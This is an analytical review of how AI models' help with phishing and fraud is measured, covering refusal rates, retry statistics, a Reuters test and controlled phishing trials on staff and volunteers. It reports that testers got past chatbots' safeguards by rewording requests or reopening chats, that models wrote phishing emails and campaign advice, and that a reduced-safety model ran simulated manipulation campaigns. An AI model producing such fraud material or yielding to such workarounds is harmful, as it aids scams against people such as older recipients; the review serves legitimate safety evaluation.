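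The rate at which a model helps with fraud can depend heavily on what counts as help. For *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs* (2025), Çetin, Birinci and colleagues at Sabancı University and the University of Kent sent direct requests for phishing emails to GPT-4o and Gemini through their APIs, the connections that let software use a model. GPT-4o complied with 50 of 70 requests (71%) and Gemini with 10 (14%). But only 14 of GPT-4o's emails contained a link or button to click, while all 10 of Gemini's did. If only emails with a link or button count as help, GPT-4o's rate falls to 20% and Gemini's stays at 14%. If the emails must also sound urgent, GPT-4o's rate falls to zero and Gemini's is still 14%.

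A checklist like this suits only some crimes. Business email compromise doesn't need a link, and a generic greeting, also on the checklist, would spoil a spear phishing email. Testers have to base their criteria for usable help on the threat model.

### How much a clean result proves

A model that complies with 3% of fraudulent requests has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of refusing all 100 requests in a test. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 refusals out of 100 therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If a model refuses all n requests and n is large, the limit is about 3/n. For 10 requests, the exact limit is 26%.

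If a model helps with 3% of fraudulent requests, someone who tries ten times has about a 26% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰). To keep that chance below 1%, the model must help with no more than 0.1% of requests. Showing this takes about 3,000 tests in which the model never helps.

This calculation assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. An average of 3% could also mean that three requests in 100 always work and the rest never do, in which case repeating a failed request would not help. Running each request several times shows which explanation is closer to the truth. Chance plays at least some part, because in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a 2025 Reuters investigation, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request for a phishing email and then fulfilled the same request minutes later in a new chat.

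Developers already report the effect of retries for prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic cites, a single attack on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 8.6%, so assuming independence overstates the danger somewhat but comes much closer than the single-attempt figure. A fraud test could also report success rates for both one attempt and several.

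Repeating the same requests doesn't replace testing a variety of them, though. Çetin and colleagues sent each prompt ten times, so 60 replies come from only six prompts. In one group, Gemini produced phishing websites in 10 of 60 replies, which could mean that one prompt always worked and the other five never did. If prompts behave like that, the effective sample size is six, and even six prompts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 39%.

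### The chatbots of 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, Çetin and colleagues tested four models. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini both through the API and on the web, which made six systems in total. They wrote seven direct prompts and six elaborate ones, which were more detailed and avoided any sign of bad intent. Two reviewers assessed each reply. The table shows how often each system produced a phishing email.

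| System | Direct prompts | Elaborate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, API | 14% | 97% |
| Gemini, web | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, API | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, web | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 87% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 100% |

Llama and Mixtral, the two open-weight models, rarely refused either kind of prompt. The hosted models refused some direct requests but almost no elaborate ones. Some of that compliance may be appropriate, because a model should often fulfil an email request that shows no sign of bad intent. The study included no legitimate requests that resembled the fraudulent ones, so its results can't distinguish poor safeguards from ordinary helpfulness.

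The systems also produced 627 phishing web pages, but only 32 came with the code behind the page, which a criminal would need to collect passwords. The prompts hadn't asked for that code, so the low number is only weak evidence that the models couldn't write it.

A year later, Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, to follow phishing emails from the chatbot to the recipient. Reporters tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Grok wrote a phishing email aimed at older people when asked. The other five mostly refused if the intent was obvious, but the testers got past the safeguards of every chatbot. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek also wrote fake tax demands and bank alerts, and gave detailed advice on running a whole campaign. Claude and Gemini were firmer on some requests, and kept refusing one that ChatGPT and Meta AI refused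 at first but fulfilled in a new chat. Gemini did write a phishing email for a reporter and suggest when to send it. Google then said it had added safeguards.

Heiding and Lermen tested the six models behind these chatbots more systematically. They sent each model 40 prompts through the API, in four groups of ten. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more groups. With only ten prompts in a group, a 70% result is consistent with a true rate of about 40% to 89%, so the test can distinguish strict models from lenient ones but can't rank models with similar scores.

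The reporters had little trouble getting phishing emails out of GPT-5, although it was one of the two strictest models in the test of 40 fixed prompts. They used the chat product and could reply when the model refused. A fixed test can therefore make a model look safer than it is when a user keeps talking to it.

For the trial on people, the reporters generated several dozen emails with five of the chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. They left out Gemini because they had too few volunteers to test all six chatbots. The 108 volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three of the nine emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked, but because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

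Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from Proofpoint, whose clients' staff fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. But Proofpoint's rate is per email and the 11% is per person. The volunteers received 268 emails in total, so their rate per email was 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's. On that measure the chatbots' emails do not look twice as effective as ordinary test emails, though the two groups of people are too different for this to prove much.

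Meta AI's 91 emails drew eight of the clicks, Grok's 83 drew three and Claude's 22 drew one. Nobody clicked on DeepSeek's 40 emails or ChatGPT's 33. (The email counts add up to 269, one more than the stated total.) Reuters is right to warn against comparing the chatbots, though Heiding and Lermen call Meta's models the most successful. If every email had a 4.5% chance of a click, 40 emails would still draw none about 16% of the time. The reporters also picked the emails by hand, so the differences may reflect their choices.

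Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the click rate, but participants knew about the study and got several emails within a few days, which may have lowered it. A bigger limitation is that nobody received a phishing email written by a person, so the trial shows that chatbots can write emails that some older people click on, but not whether those emails work better than what criminals already send. The trial also did not measure what people did after clicking. Larger trials have since compared human and machine writing directly.

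### What newer models do

Developers have replaced all of these models, and the newer ones refuse most harmful requests in developers' own tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports results for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 94.7% of harmful requests through the API and 99.5% on the chat website claude.ai, where it follows Anthropic's standing instructions. It refused none of the sensitive but legitimate requests through the API and 0.34% of them on the website.

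A harmful reply was therefore about 11 times as likely through the API, which someone automating a campaign would probably use. In the Kent and Sabancı test, by contrast, the websites were more compliant than the APIs, so a result for one way of reaching a model can't be assumed to hold for another.

The rates cover all 16 areas together, so they don't show how the model handles fraud. Most of the model's decline on the API since Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, and its record on fraud could be much better or worse than the average. Anthropic lists fraud among the risks its Usage Policy covers, so it presumably has the data to publish a separate figure.

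Models seem to refuse less when they act as agents. Anthropic (2026) gave models control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or abuse at scale. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5% of them. The smaller Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. The tasks differ from the chat requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they fit Heiding and colleagues' suspicion that safeguards weaken when a model works with tools. The refusal rates also don't show how much usable help the models gave.

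Developers also set thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. In a summary of its compliance framework, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not fraud. Its September system card adds two tiers for "harmful manipulation", which concern influence campaigns. A model reaches the first tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in such a campaign. It reaches the second if it can run a whole campaign with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships and exploit trust by itself.

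Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage voters and one to inflame social divisions. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range for the second tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated. The version with full safety training refused both tasks. The scores are some reason to worry about fraud, since a romance scammer also has to build trust and exploit it, but the test didn't measure whether a model could persuade anyone to hand over money.

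Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, according to a summary by the company Future AGI. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted by Reuters, found the model useful for drafting phishing emails. OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, but ChatGPT was still writing phishing emails for reporters in 2025.

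### If criminals can run their own models

One objection to this testing is that a criminal who gets a refusal can download an open-weight model instead. Mai and colleagues tested two such models that had been retrained to remove their safeguards. These gave ready-to-use help in 22.5% of replies, about four times the rate for all models. One was a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. When the prompts gave a legitimate-sounding purpose, this model's average score was 3.26 out of 6, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strictest model in the test.

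But some criminals use hosted models anyway. Three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, rehearse roles and answer victims' questions. Perhaps it was easier to use or better than the free alternatives. Refusals would have done little to stop them, because translating a message is an ordinary request. A provider that monitors accounts has a better chance of stopping them, because it can see the same user handling dozens of such conversations a day. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they look for this kind of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic (2025) describes criminals using AI at every stage of fraud.

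Refusals matter least for generic phishing, because a small open-weight model can write the one message needed. They matter more for scams that take weeks of conversation with each of many victims, because model quality probably makes more difference there. Monitoring also has limits, because a gang can spread its work over many accounts and several providers.

An evaluator can measure how much refusals hinder an attacker by giving the same tasks to a hosted model and to an open-weight model without safeguards. If the open-weight model's emails are nearly as good, the hosted model's refusals barely hinder the attacker. Testing the provider's monitoring requires the provider's agreement. The tester would run a whole simulated campaign from an ordinary account and count how many requests go through before the provider steps in. Anthropic's published refusal rates don't measure the effect of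 monitoring, because the company calculates them without its real-time checks and later investigations.

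## Measuring how people respond: controlled phishing trials

A model's readiness to write phishing emails matters only if people fall for them. The most direct way to measure this is to send harmless versions to people who don't know which emails belong to the test, and count how many open the link. Trials of AI-written emails have produced click rates from under 4% to 56%. Click rates seem to depend more on who receives an email and what it is about than on whether a person or a model wrote it.

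### Approval, consent and debriefing

A phishing trial deceives people, often people who never agreed to take part, so someone outside the research team has to approve it. In the United States this is usually an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on human subjects. One of these boards reviewed the trial by Heiding and colleagues. Many European universities have no such board. For the trial at TU Braunschweig in Germany, Czybik and colleagues instead went to data protection officers, the security office and the staff council, an elected body that represents employees.

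The people who approve a trial should read the emails as well as the plan. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on 9,129 employees of a large public university, where a committee with members from legal affairs, human resources and other departments reviewed the emails first. Some emails still cause problems. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a trial with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company cancelled a planned ninth email, which imitated fraud in the chief executive's name, because it caused too much confusion.

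Researchers can recruit volunteers or build the trial into training that an employer already runs. Volunteers consent, but researchers can't tell them exactly what is coming without making them suspicious. Heiding and colleagues told theirs to expect targeted marketing emails and mentioned neither phishing nor click tracking. In workplace trials, staff usually have no choice. The Braunschweig training was mandatory, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could be punished for clicking. This also meant that staff couldn't withdraw afterwards, because the researchers couldn't identify their clicks.

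Researchers should tell participants soon afterwards that the phishing emails were part of a trial. At Braunschweig, the link led to a page that explained the exercise, and everyone received a further message a week after the last phishing email. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, people who entered their login details immediately saw a warning page, and the system did not store those details.

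### Groups, messages and delivery

Researchers should assign people to messages at random, because some groups click more often than others. Bethany and colleagues found that 14.1% of student workers clicked, against 8.5% of staff in miscellaneous roles. An email sent mostly to student workers would have seemed more persuasive than it was.

Someone who spots a phishing email may also warn the whole office, which protects colleagues from that email more than from one with different wording. A generic email sent to thousands of people in one workplace may therefore get a lower click rate than if each workplace received a few copies. Researchers can look for this by checking whether click rates fall over the first hours and days.

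A control message should differ from the message under test only in the feature that the trial is meant to measure. To test personalised emails by a model, researchers need a generic email, which shows what personalisation adds, and a personalised email by a human, which shows how the model compares with a skilled writer. (The Reuters test with older volunteers had neither.)

Bethany and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of authorship. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three emails, then lightly edited the professional's versions to match the model's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The editing stopped those features from skewing the comparison, but it also removed any advantage the professional might have gained by handling them better.

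Researchers must next decide whether the emails have to get past a spam filter. If the filter lets everything through, the click rate measures only how people respond. Czybik and colleagues took this approach, as did Bethany and colleagues. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through ordinary filters, which is more realistic. But the filters blocked some drafts of the control email, which the researchers had adapted from real spam, so they toned down the text until it got through. Their control click rate is therefore for spam edited to pass a filter. They had expected less than 5% of people to click on it, and 12% did.

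Each email needs its own link so the server can record which email led to a click. Security software often opens links to inspect them, which can look like a person clicking. Sending a few test emails to unused mailboxes will show whether this happens.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

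Here p₁ and p₂ are the true click rates of the two messages. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For click rates of 4% and 10%, n is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.09) / 0.0036, or about 280.

| True click rates | People per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 45% | about 25 |
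| 4% and 10% | about 280 |
| 44% and 54% | about 390 |
| 6% and 10% | about 720 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

The number of people a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in response rates, so small differences need very large trials. A trial large enough to show that an AI-written email beats ordinary spam can easily be far too small to show whether it beats an email written by an expert.

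The formula allows for chance differences between people but not between emails. If everyone in a group gets the same email, the trial can show that this email did better than another, but not that the same writer's next email would also do better, however many people take part. Testers should therefore use several emails of each kind, but few published trials do.

### The Braunschweig trial

At the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Czybik and colleagues presented the largest trial of personalised AI-written phishing, which covered 7,741 university staff. They searched the web using each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. The other 3,731 could only be sent generic emails.

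For the automated personal emails, software took the first five search results for each email address. One small open-weight model picked out facts about the person, and another turned them into a profile. A third chose a plausible sender from a list of invented ones, and a fine-tuned version of that third model wrote the email. Most of the emails were about university matters such as conferences, seminars and collaborations. The 100 handwritten emails used the same invented senders and drew on up to five web pages per person.

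Each generic group got a single email. The handwritten one asked people to reset a password and was reused from the university's earlier phishing exercises with the service name changed. The other was a survey invitation about communication within the university, which the researchers chose from three drafts written by GPT-4o.

A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a message announcing the exercise, with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The phishing emails went out over the following two weeks. The researchers read every email beforehand and removed four with inappropriate content.

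The paper reports click rates of 10.0% for automated personal emails, 24.2% for handwritten personal ones, 3.7% for the generic AI-written email and 4.1% for the generic handwritten one. The 10.0% is a share of all emails sent. The other three rates count only delivered emails, and on that basis the first would be 10.4%.

A bigger problem is that the personal and generic emails went to different groups of people. Everyone who received a personal email had public information online, but about 86% of those who received a generic one had none. The claim in the paper's abstract that personalisation "almost triples the click rate" is based on comparing these two groups.

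The right comparison is with the 600 randomly chosen staff who had public information but received a generic email. Their results are in the paper's appendix.

| Email | Clicks among all recipients | Clicks among recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by a model | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | the same |
| Personal, by hand | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | the same |
| Generic, by a model | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
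| Generic, by hand | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |

All the figures in the table are for delivered emails. In a like-for-like comparison, the automated personal emails drew 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic AI-written email and 2.1 times as many as the human-written one. The tripling was due at least as much to who received the emails as to their content. People with public information about them clicked on the survey invitation about twice as often as people without it, perhaps because more of them read their email regularly.

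The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.5 runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so the result is compatible with no advantage. Counting all emails sent, rather than only those delivered, gives a ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.6. The second calculation is arguably better here, because counting only delivered emails can unbalance the groups if delivery differs between them. Only 88% of the generic AI-written emails to this group arrived, compared with 96% of the personal ones. Recipients were assigned at random, so something about the email or the way it was sent must have affected delivery.

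Pooling the two generic emails gives a firmer estimate: the personalised email drew about 1.8 times as many clicks, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 2.5. Personalisation probably did help, but by a factor of nearly two rather than three. This estimate still depends on the two emails chosen as controls. Staff had seen similar password emails in earlier exercises, and in 2024 two of those drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients. The advantage might have been smaller against a less familiar generic email.

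Other versions of the headline need the same correction. The paper also says that personalisation "yields 2.74 higher click rates", a figure that comes from comparing all personal emails, including the handwritten ones, with all generic emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives "three times" in its summary and 2.4 times in its text. The 2.4 fits a comparison with the handwritten generic email, again across different groups of people.

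The comparison between human and automated personal emails is sounder, because the researchers randomly picked the 100 recipients of human-written emails from staff with public information. The interval for the human-written emails' 24.2% rate runs from about 17% to 34%, well above the automated rate. But one person wrote all 100 emails, so the result may reflect that person's skill more than human ability in general.

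### When more information did not help

Czybik and colleagues split the staff who had public information about them into three groups of about 1,300, by the length of the profile the model had written about each person. They expected longer profiles to make the emails more convincing.

| Length of profile | Clicked on the automated personal email | Clicked on either generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
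| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made hardly any difference. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to paraphrase when it had a lot of material, which lost the details that made an email feel personal. Their measurements support this only slightly. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, and such a small difference seems unlikely to have halved the click rate.

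Who the recipients were may explain the result better. People with a lot of information online are probably more often professors and other senior academics, who get many dubious conference invitations. That could make them wary of the topics the model kept choosing, while leaving them about as likely as anyone else to fall for a password email. This explanation fits the right-hand column, although each figure there comes from only about 180 people.

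A trial could separate the two explanations by taking people with long profiles and randomly giving the model either the whole profile or a few lines of it. If messages written from the short version worked better, the cause would be the model's poor handling of long profiles. A better model would then remove the protection that these people seem to have.

### Would real click rates be higher?

The researchers call their 10.0% a lower bound for real attacks, because they warned staff in advance, tested people who had already had training and used only small models. They cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. Exempting the emails from the spam filter pushes the figure up, but probably not by much. When the researchers ran their emails through the university's filter, it flagged one out of 3,949.

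BIFOLD suggests that the true effect is larger, but a higher click rate doesn't imply a larger advantage for personalisation. Awareness training mostly teaches people to recognise generic phishing, such as urgent requests to reset a password. Among people without that training, clicks on the generic email might rise more than clicks on the personalised one, which would shrink the ratio of personalised to generic clicks. Better models would raise that ratio, and the trial can't show which effect is stronger.

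The researchers also treat their handwritten emails, without good reason, as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. Someone who spends seven minutes on each target is working quickly, and a more careful person or a better model could exceed 24%.

### The trial with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues offered their 101 volunteers a $5 gift card or a donation to charity, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The number of clicks in each group can be calculated from the percentages in the paper.

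| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human checks | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The automated emails outperformed the spam by 42 percentage points, and even the low end of the confidence interval is about 17 points. About 40% of the people who got AI-written emails said afterwards that the personal details had made them trust the message, while nobody in the control group said this.

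The trial shows much less about how the automated emails compare with the experts'. The percentages were equal, but with so few people, either kind of email could really be about 26 percentage points better than the other. The researchers had calculated that 100 to 125 participants would be enough if the effect was large, as it was in the comparison with spam. Groups of 25 would probably miss any difference between two good emails that was smaller than about 35 points.

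A mistake also affected the experts' result. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered all of the remaining text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The correctly formatted email therefore had a click rate of 38%, so the exact tie at 54% was partly luck. Heiding and colleagues point out that the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, and they wonder whether the mistake made the email look more human. A larger link is also easier to hit by accident, especially on a phone.

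### How 54% and 10% can both be right

The click rate for automated emails was about five times as high in the volunteer trial as in the Braunschweig trial. Part of the difference also appeared with the control emails, as 12% of volunteers clicked on the edited spam, while 6% of Braunschweig staff with public information clicked on a generic email. Personalisation then multiplied the click rate by 4.7 among the volunteers and by about 1.8 among the staff, which brings the overall difference to roughly fivefold (2 × 4.7 ÷ 1.8). This split is only a rough guide, because the volunteers' control rate comes from three clicks and the two trials used different control emails.

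Unsurprisingly, the volunteers clicked more on everything. They had agreed to receive marketing emails, while the Braunschweig staff had just been told that someone would try to trick them.

There are also good reasons why personalisation helped the emails sent to volunteers more. The software could easily find the right person from their sign-up details, and it used much more capable models than the small ones at Braunschweig. Many volunteers were students or researchers looking for opportunities, which the emails offered. One wrote that they were already applying for similar research programmes.

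The 54% click rate comes from people who are easy to identify, expect relevant offers and had no warning, while the 10% comes from trained and warned employees who received emails from weaker models, so neither rate applies to AI-written phishing in general. The best starting point for estimating a particular company's risk is the trial whose participants are most like its staff. For most companies, that is probably the Braunschweig trial.

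Response rates vary widely even among employers. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analyses three years of phishing exercises at 36 organisations, with more than 68,000 delivered emails, and finds significant differences between industries. An evaluation at one organisation therefore needs its own control group, because another employer's response rate could differ from that organisation's by more than the effect being measured.

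### Do models match human writers?

The two trials also got different results when comparing models with people, perhaps because the human writers had different tasks. In the volunteer trial, automated emails tied with those of the experts, who wrote one email for their whole group while the model researched each person. At Braunschweig, the human author also researched each person, and the automated emails did less than half as well. A model that ties with a good template can still lose to someone who writes individual emails, particularly if the model is small.

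Bethany and colleagues kept personalisation out of the comparison. Their trial simulated lateral phishing, in which a criminal takes over an employee's account and sends emails from it, so the emails appeared to come from inside the university. One was a supervisor's request for information about professional development, one offered glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and one offered a job.

Overall, 10.9% of recipients clicked on the professional's emails and 12.2% on GPT-4's. One of the paper's tables marks this difference as significant, but the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Because the trial was large, its near-tie is much stronger evidence of similar performance than the near-tie among the volunteers. The click rate for GPT-4's emails could plausibly be from slightly lower than the professional's to about 2.5 percentage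 points higher.

The totals don't show that GPT-4 clearly outperformed the professional on the eclipse email. GPT-4's version drew clicks from 10.3% of recipients, compared with 6.7% for the professional's. For each of the other emails, the two versions did about equally well. Bethany and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes do better than people. But this difference comes from a single pair of emails, and the professional might have beaten GPT-4 with a second attempt.

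The topic of the email mattered far more than its author. The supervisor's request had a click rate of 21.5% and the job offer 4.7%, though both came from internal addresses and went to similar people. The apparent effect of personalisation at Braunschweig may therefore be partly an effect of topic, because the personal emails there were mostly about academic events and the generic ones were about a password and a survey. A trial should include a generic conference invitation to show how much the topic achieves without any research on the recipient, even if choosing a suitable topic is arguably what personalisation means.

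Czybik and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 participants, which compared AI-written emails with traditional phishing and with emails containing QR codes. Click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. Rates from small companies should be interpreted cautiously, since six clicks in a firm of 20 people give a rate of 30%. Like Bethany and colleagues, Weinz and colleagues used fixed emails instead of writing a different one for each person, so their results concern generic phishing.

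*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 112 participants. Emails written by people using psychological techniques reached click rates of 69% to 79%, compared with 30% to 44% for GPT-4's. Within two years, the two tied at 54% in the later trial. Models probably improved in that time, but about half of the gap closed because the human emails did worse.

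| Trial | What the person wrote | What the model wrote | Person's click rate | Model's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding | Emails using psychological techniques | Emails by GPT-4 | 69% to 79% | 30% to 44% |
| Bethany and colleagues | Three generic emails | Three generic emails | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | One email for the whole group | An email for each person | 54% | 54% |
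| Czybik and colleagues | An email for each person | An email for each person | 24.2% | 10.0% |

There is good evidence that models can match people at writing generic phishing emails. For emails tailored to individual targets, only the Braunschweig trial directly compares models with people doing the same task, and it used small models that were already well behind the best. No published trial on this scale has tested a leading model against a person who researches every target, possibly in part because of the manual work involved. If the true rates were 24% and 20%, each group would need almost 1,700 people, and writing one group's emails by hand at seven minutes each would take about 200 hours. If a leading model did as badly as the small ones, about 110 people per group would be enough to show it.

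### After the click

Some people may click on a phishing email to take a closer look, even if they suspect something is wrong, so a click does not prove that the email deceived them. Czybik and colleagues invited everyone who clicked to fill in a questionnaire. Respondents who had received automated personal emails rated curiosity as their strongest motive, at 4.0 on a scale up to 5, and on average leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. This evidence is weak because fewer than 4% of the people who clicked completed the questionnaire.

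The next step towards a loss is usually typing in a password. The Braunschweig trial and the trial with volunteers stopped before that step. Bethany and colleagues measured it, and their results would change how a tester ranks the emails.

| Email topic | Clicked | Entered data | Share of those who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.5% | 10.9% | 50% |
| Eclipse glasses | 8.4% | 3.3% | 39% |
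| Job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% | 23% |

The supervisor's request was nearly five times as effective as the job offer when measured by clicks, and about ten times as effective when measured by data entered. Of those who clicked, 44% went on to enter data, whether a person or GPT-4 had written the emails. Testers should also record which device people used, because someone who opens the link on a phone may be unable to enter a password that is saved only on a work computer.

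Figures on stolen money have to come from real attacks. Oest and colleagues, cited by Bethany and colleagues, tracked real phishing campaigns and found that at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their login details and later had fraudulent transactions. That is near the top of the range that Heiding and colleagues took from marketing for their profit estimates, and about three times their middle value. The figure may not apply to workplace accounts, where losses can be few and large. In one incident at the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, attackers took over seven accounts and tried to divert payments overseas. The response took more than 2,000 staff hours and cost an estimated $73,500.

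A click rate leaves out reports to security staff, which can limit the damage. If one person reports a phishing email within minutes, the security team can delete it from every inbox, including those of people who would have clicked. Lain and colleagues added a reporting button to the company's email program and recorded reports alongside clicks and passwords. The click rates from Braunschweig and the volunteer trial do not account for this defence.

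Reporting could also change the comparison between generic and personal phishing. Once someone reports a generic email, the security team can easily find every copy. Personal emails all have different text, so the team has to look for something else they share. Czybik and colleagues note that the invented senders' names would have worked at Braunschweig, but an attacker can vary those too. A trial could measure the difference by recording when the first report arrives, how many people have clicked by then and how many of the remaining emails the security team can find. Speed matters because the average campaign in the study by Oest and colleagues lasted only 21 hours.

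## Testing without real victims: ratings, simulated people and staged conversations

A phishing trial on real people can take months to approve and run, and newer models have often replaced the tested ones by the time the results appear. Some trials would also be hard to justify, such as one that sends employees fake emails about their real colleagues and projects. Evaluators therefore often use substitutes. They ask people how convincing a message is or whether they would click on it, have a model grade the message, or stage a conversation in which a model or a paid volunteer plays the victim. These methods are quicker and safer, but none measures how often people fall for fraud, and readers can easily mistake their results for click rates.

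### Asking people what they would do

For *Engineered Persuasion*, published in September 2026, researchers at Brigham Young University asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs. GPT-4o used those details to write eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, then said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

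| What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Each person saw emails at every level, so differences between people can't explain the pattern. In people's answers about clicking, only the increase from the lowest level to the highest was statistically clear.

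The percentages themselves are poor forecasts of how many people would click. Participants said they would click in almost a third of responses to the least detailed emails, while only 4% to 7% of recipients at Braunschweig clicked on the generic emails. The survey had no option to ignore an email, as people do with much of their real mail. It also included no genuine emails, so it couldn't test whether people can tell them from fake ones. Knowing that the emails were fake may have made some participants more careful and others less careful, so a fixed factor can't correct the percentages.

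Mentioning a coworker may account for most of the gain at the highest level. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named sender referred to the participant's coworker, and participants said they intended to click in 47.3% of responses to these emails. The published figures imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58, lower than for emails that named just the workplace. But GPT-4o chose the sender in each email, so other differences between the emails could explain the gap.

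Of participants' 329 comments about personal details, 109 said the details made the email less convincing, often because something was wrong. One person who didn't write lesson plans, for example, received a request to collect them. The model made these mistakes even though participants had supplied the facts. An attacker who has to find the facts online would probably make more mistakes.

The survey also helps explain why Braunschweig staff with long profiles clicked less than their colleagues. Respondents who saw both more and less detailed emails found the more detailed ones more convincing, so detail itself probably didn't put the Braunschweig staff off. More likely, those staff were warier, or the small models handled long profiles badly.

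Among responses other than clicking, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, security teams will hear about personalised phishing later than generic phishing.

### Letting models grade the emails

People can't read tens of thousands of emails, so researchers often use models to judge them. In a May 2026 paper, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had five models write 17,916 emails aimed at 200 Instagram users, without sending any. Three models then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each email, such as whether it was persuasive and whether the sender seemed credible. The researchers used the majority answer to each question.

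The judges found 99.7% of GPT-4's emails persuasive, compared with 32.7% of real spear phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Claude's and Gemini's emails also scored above 97%. These scores are too close to the maximum to show which of the models writes the most effective emails. Click rates can differ widely even between well-written messages. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, they ranged from 4.7% to 21.5% depending on the topic.

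To check the model judges, two people graded 150 of the emails. The models agreed with them on 97.75% of the answers, but about 90% of the models' answers were "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with people nearly as often. The people also followed the same written rules as the models, so their agreement shows that models can apply the rules, but not that the rules predict clicks. For instance, an email could pass the test for "technical sophistication" just by including a link.

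The researchers also asked 70 people to rate emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The model-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Genuine office emails from the archive of Enron, the collapsed American energy company, averaged 3.11 among the people who saw the model-written ones. These people therefore found the model-written phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine emails. But they didn't know the senders or their projects, and without that context an old office email can look odd. The intended recipient of a phishing email, however, might notice at once that the sender's story is false.

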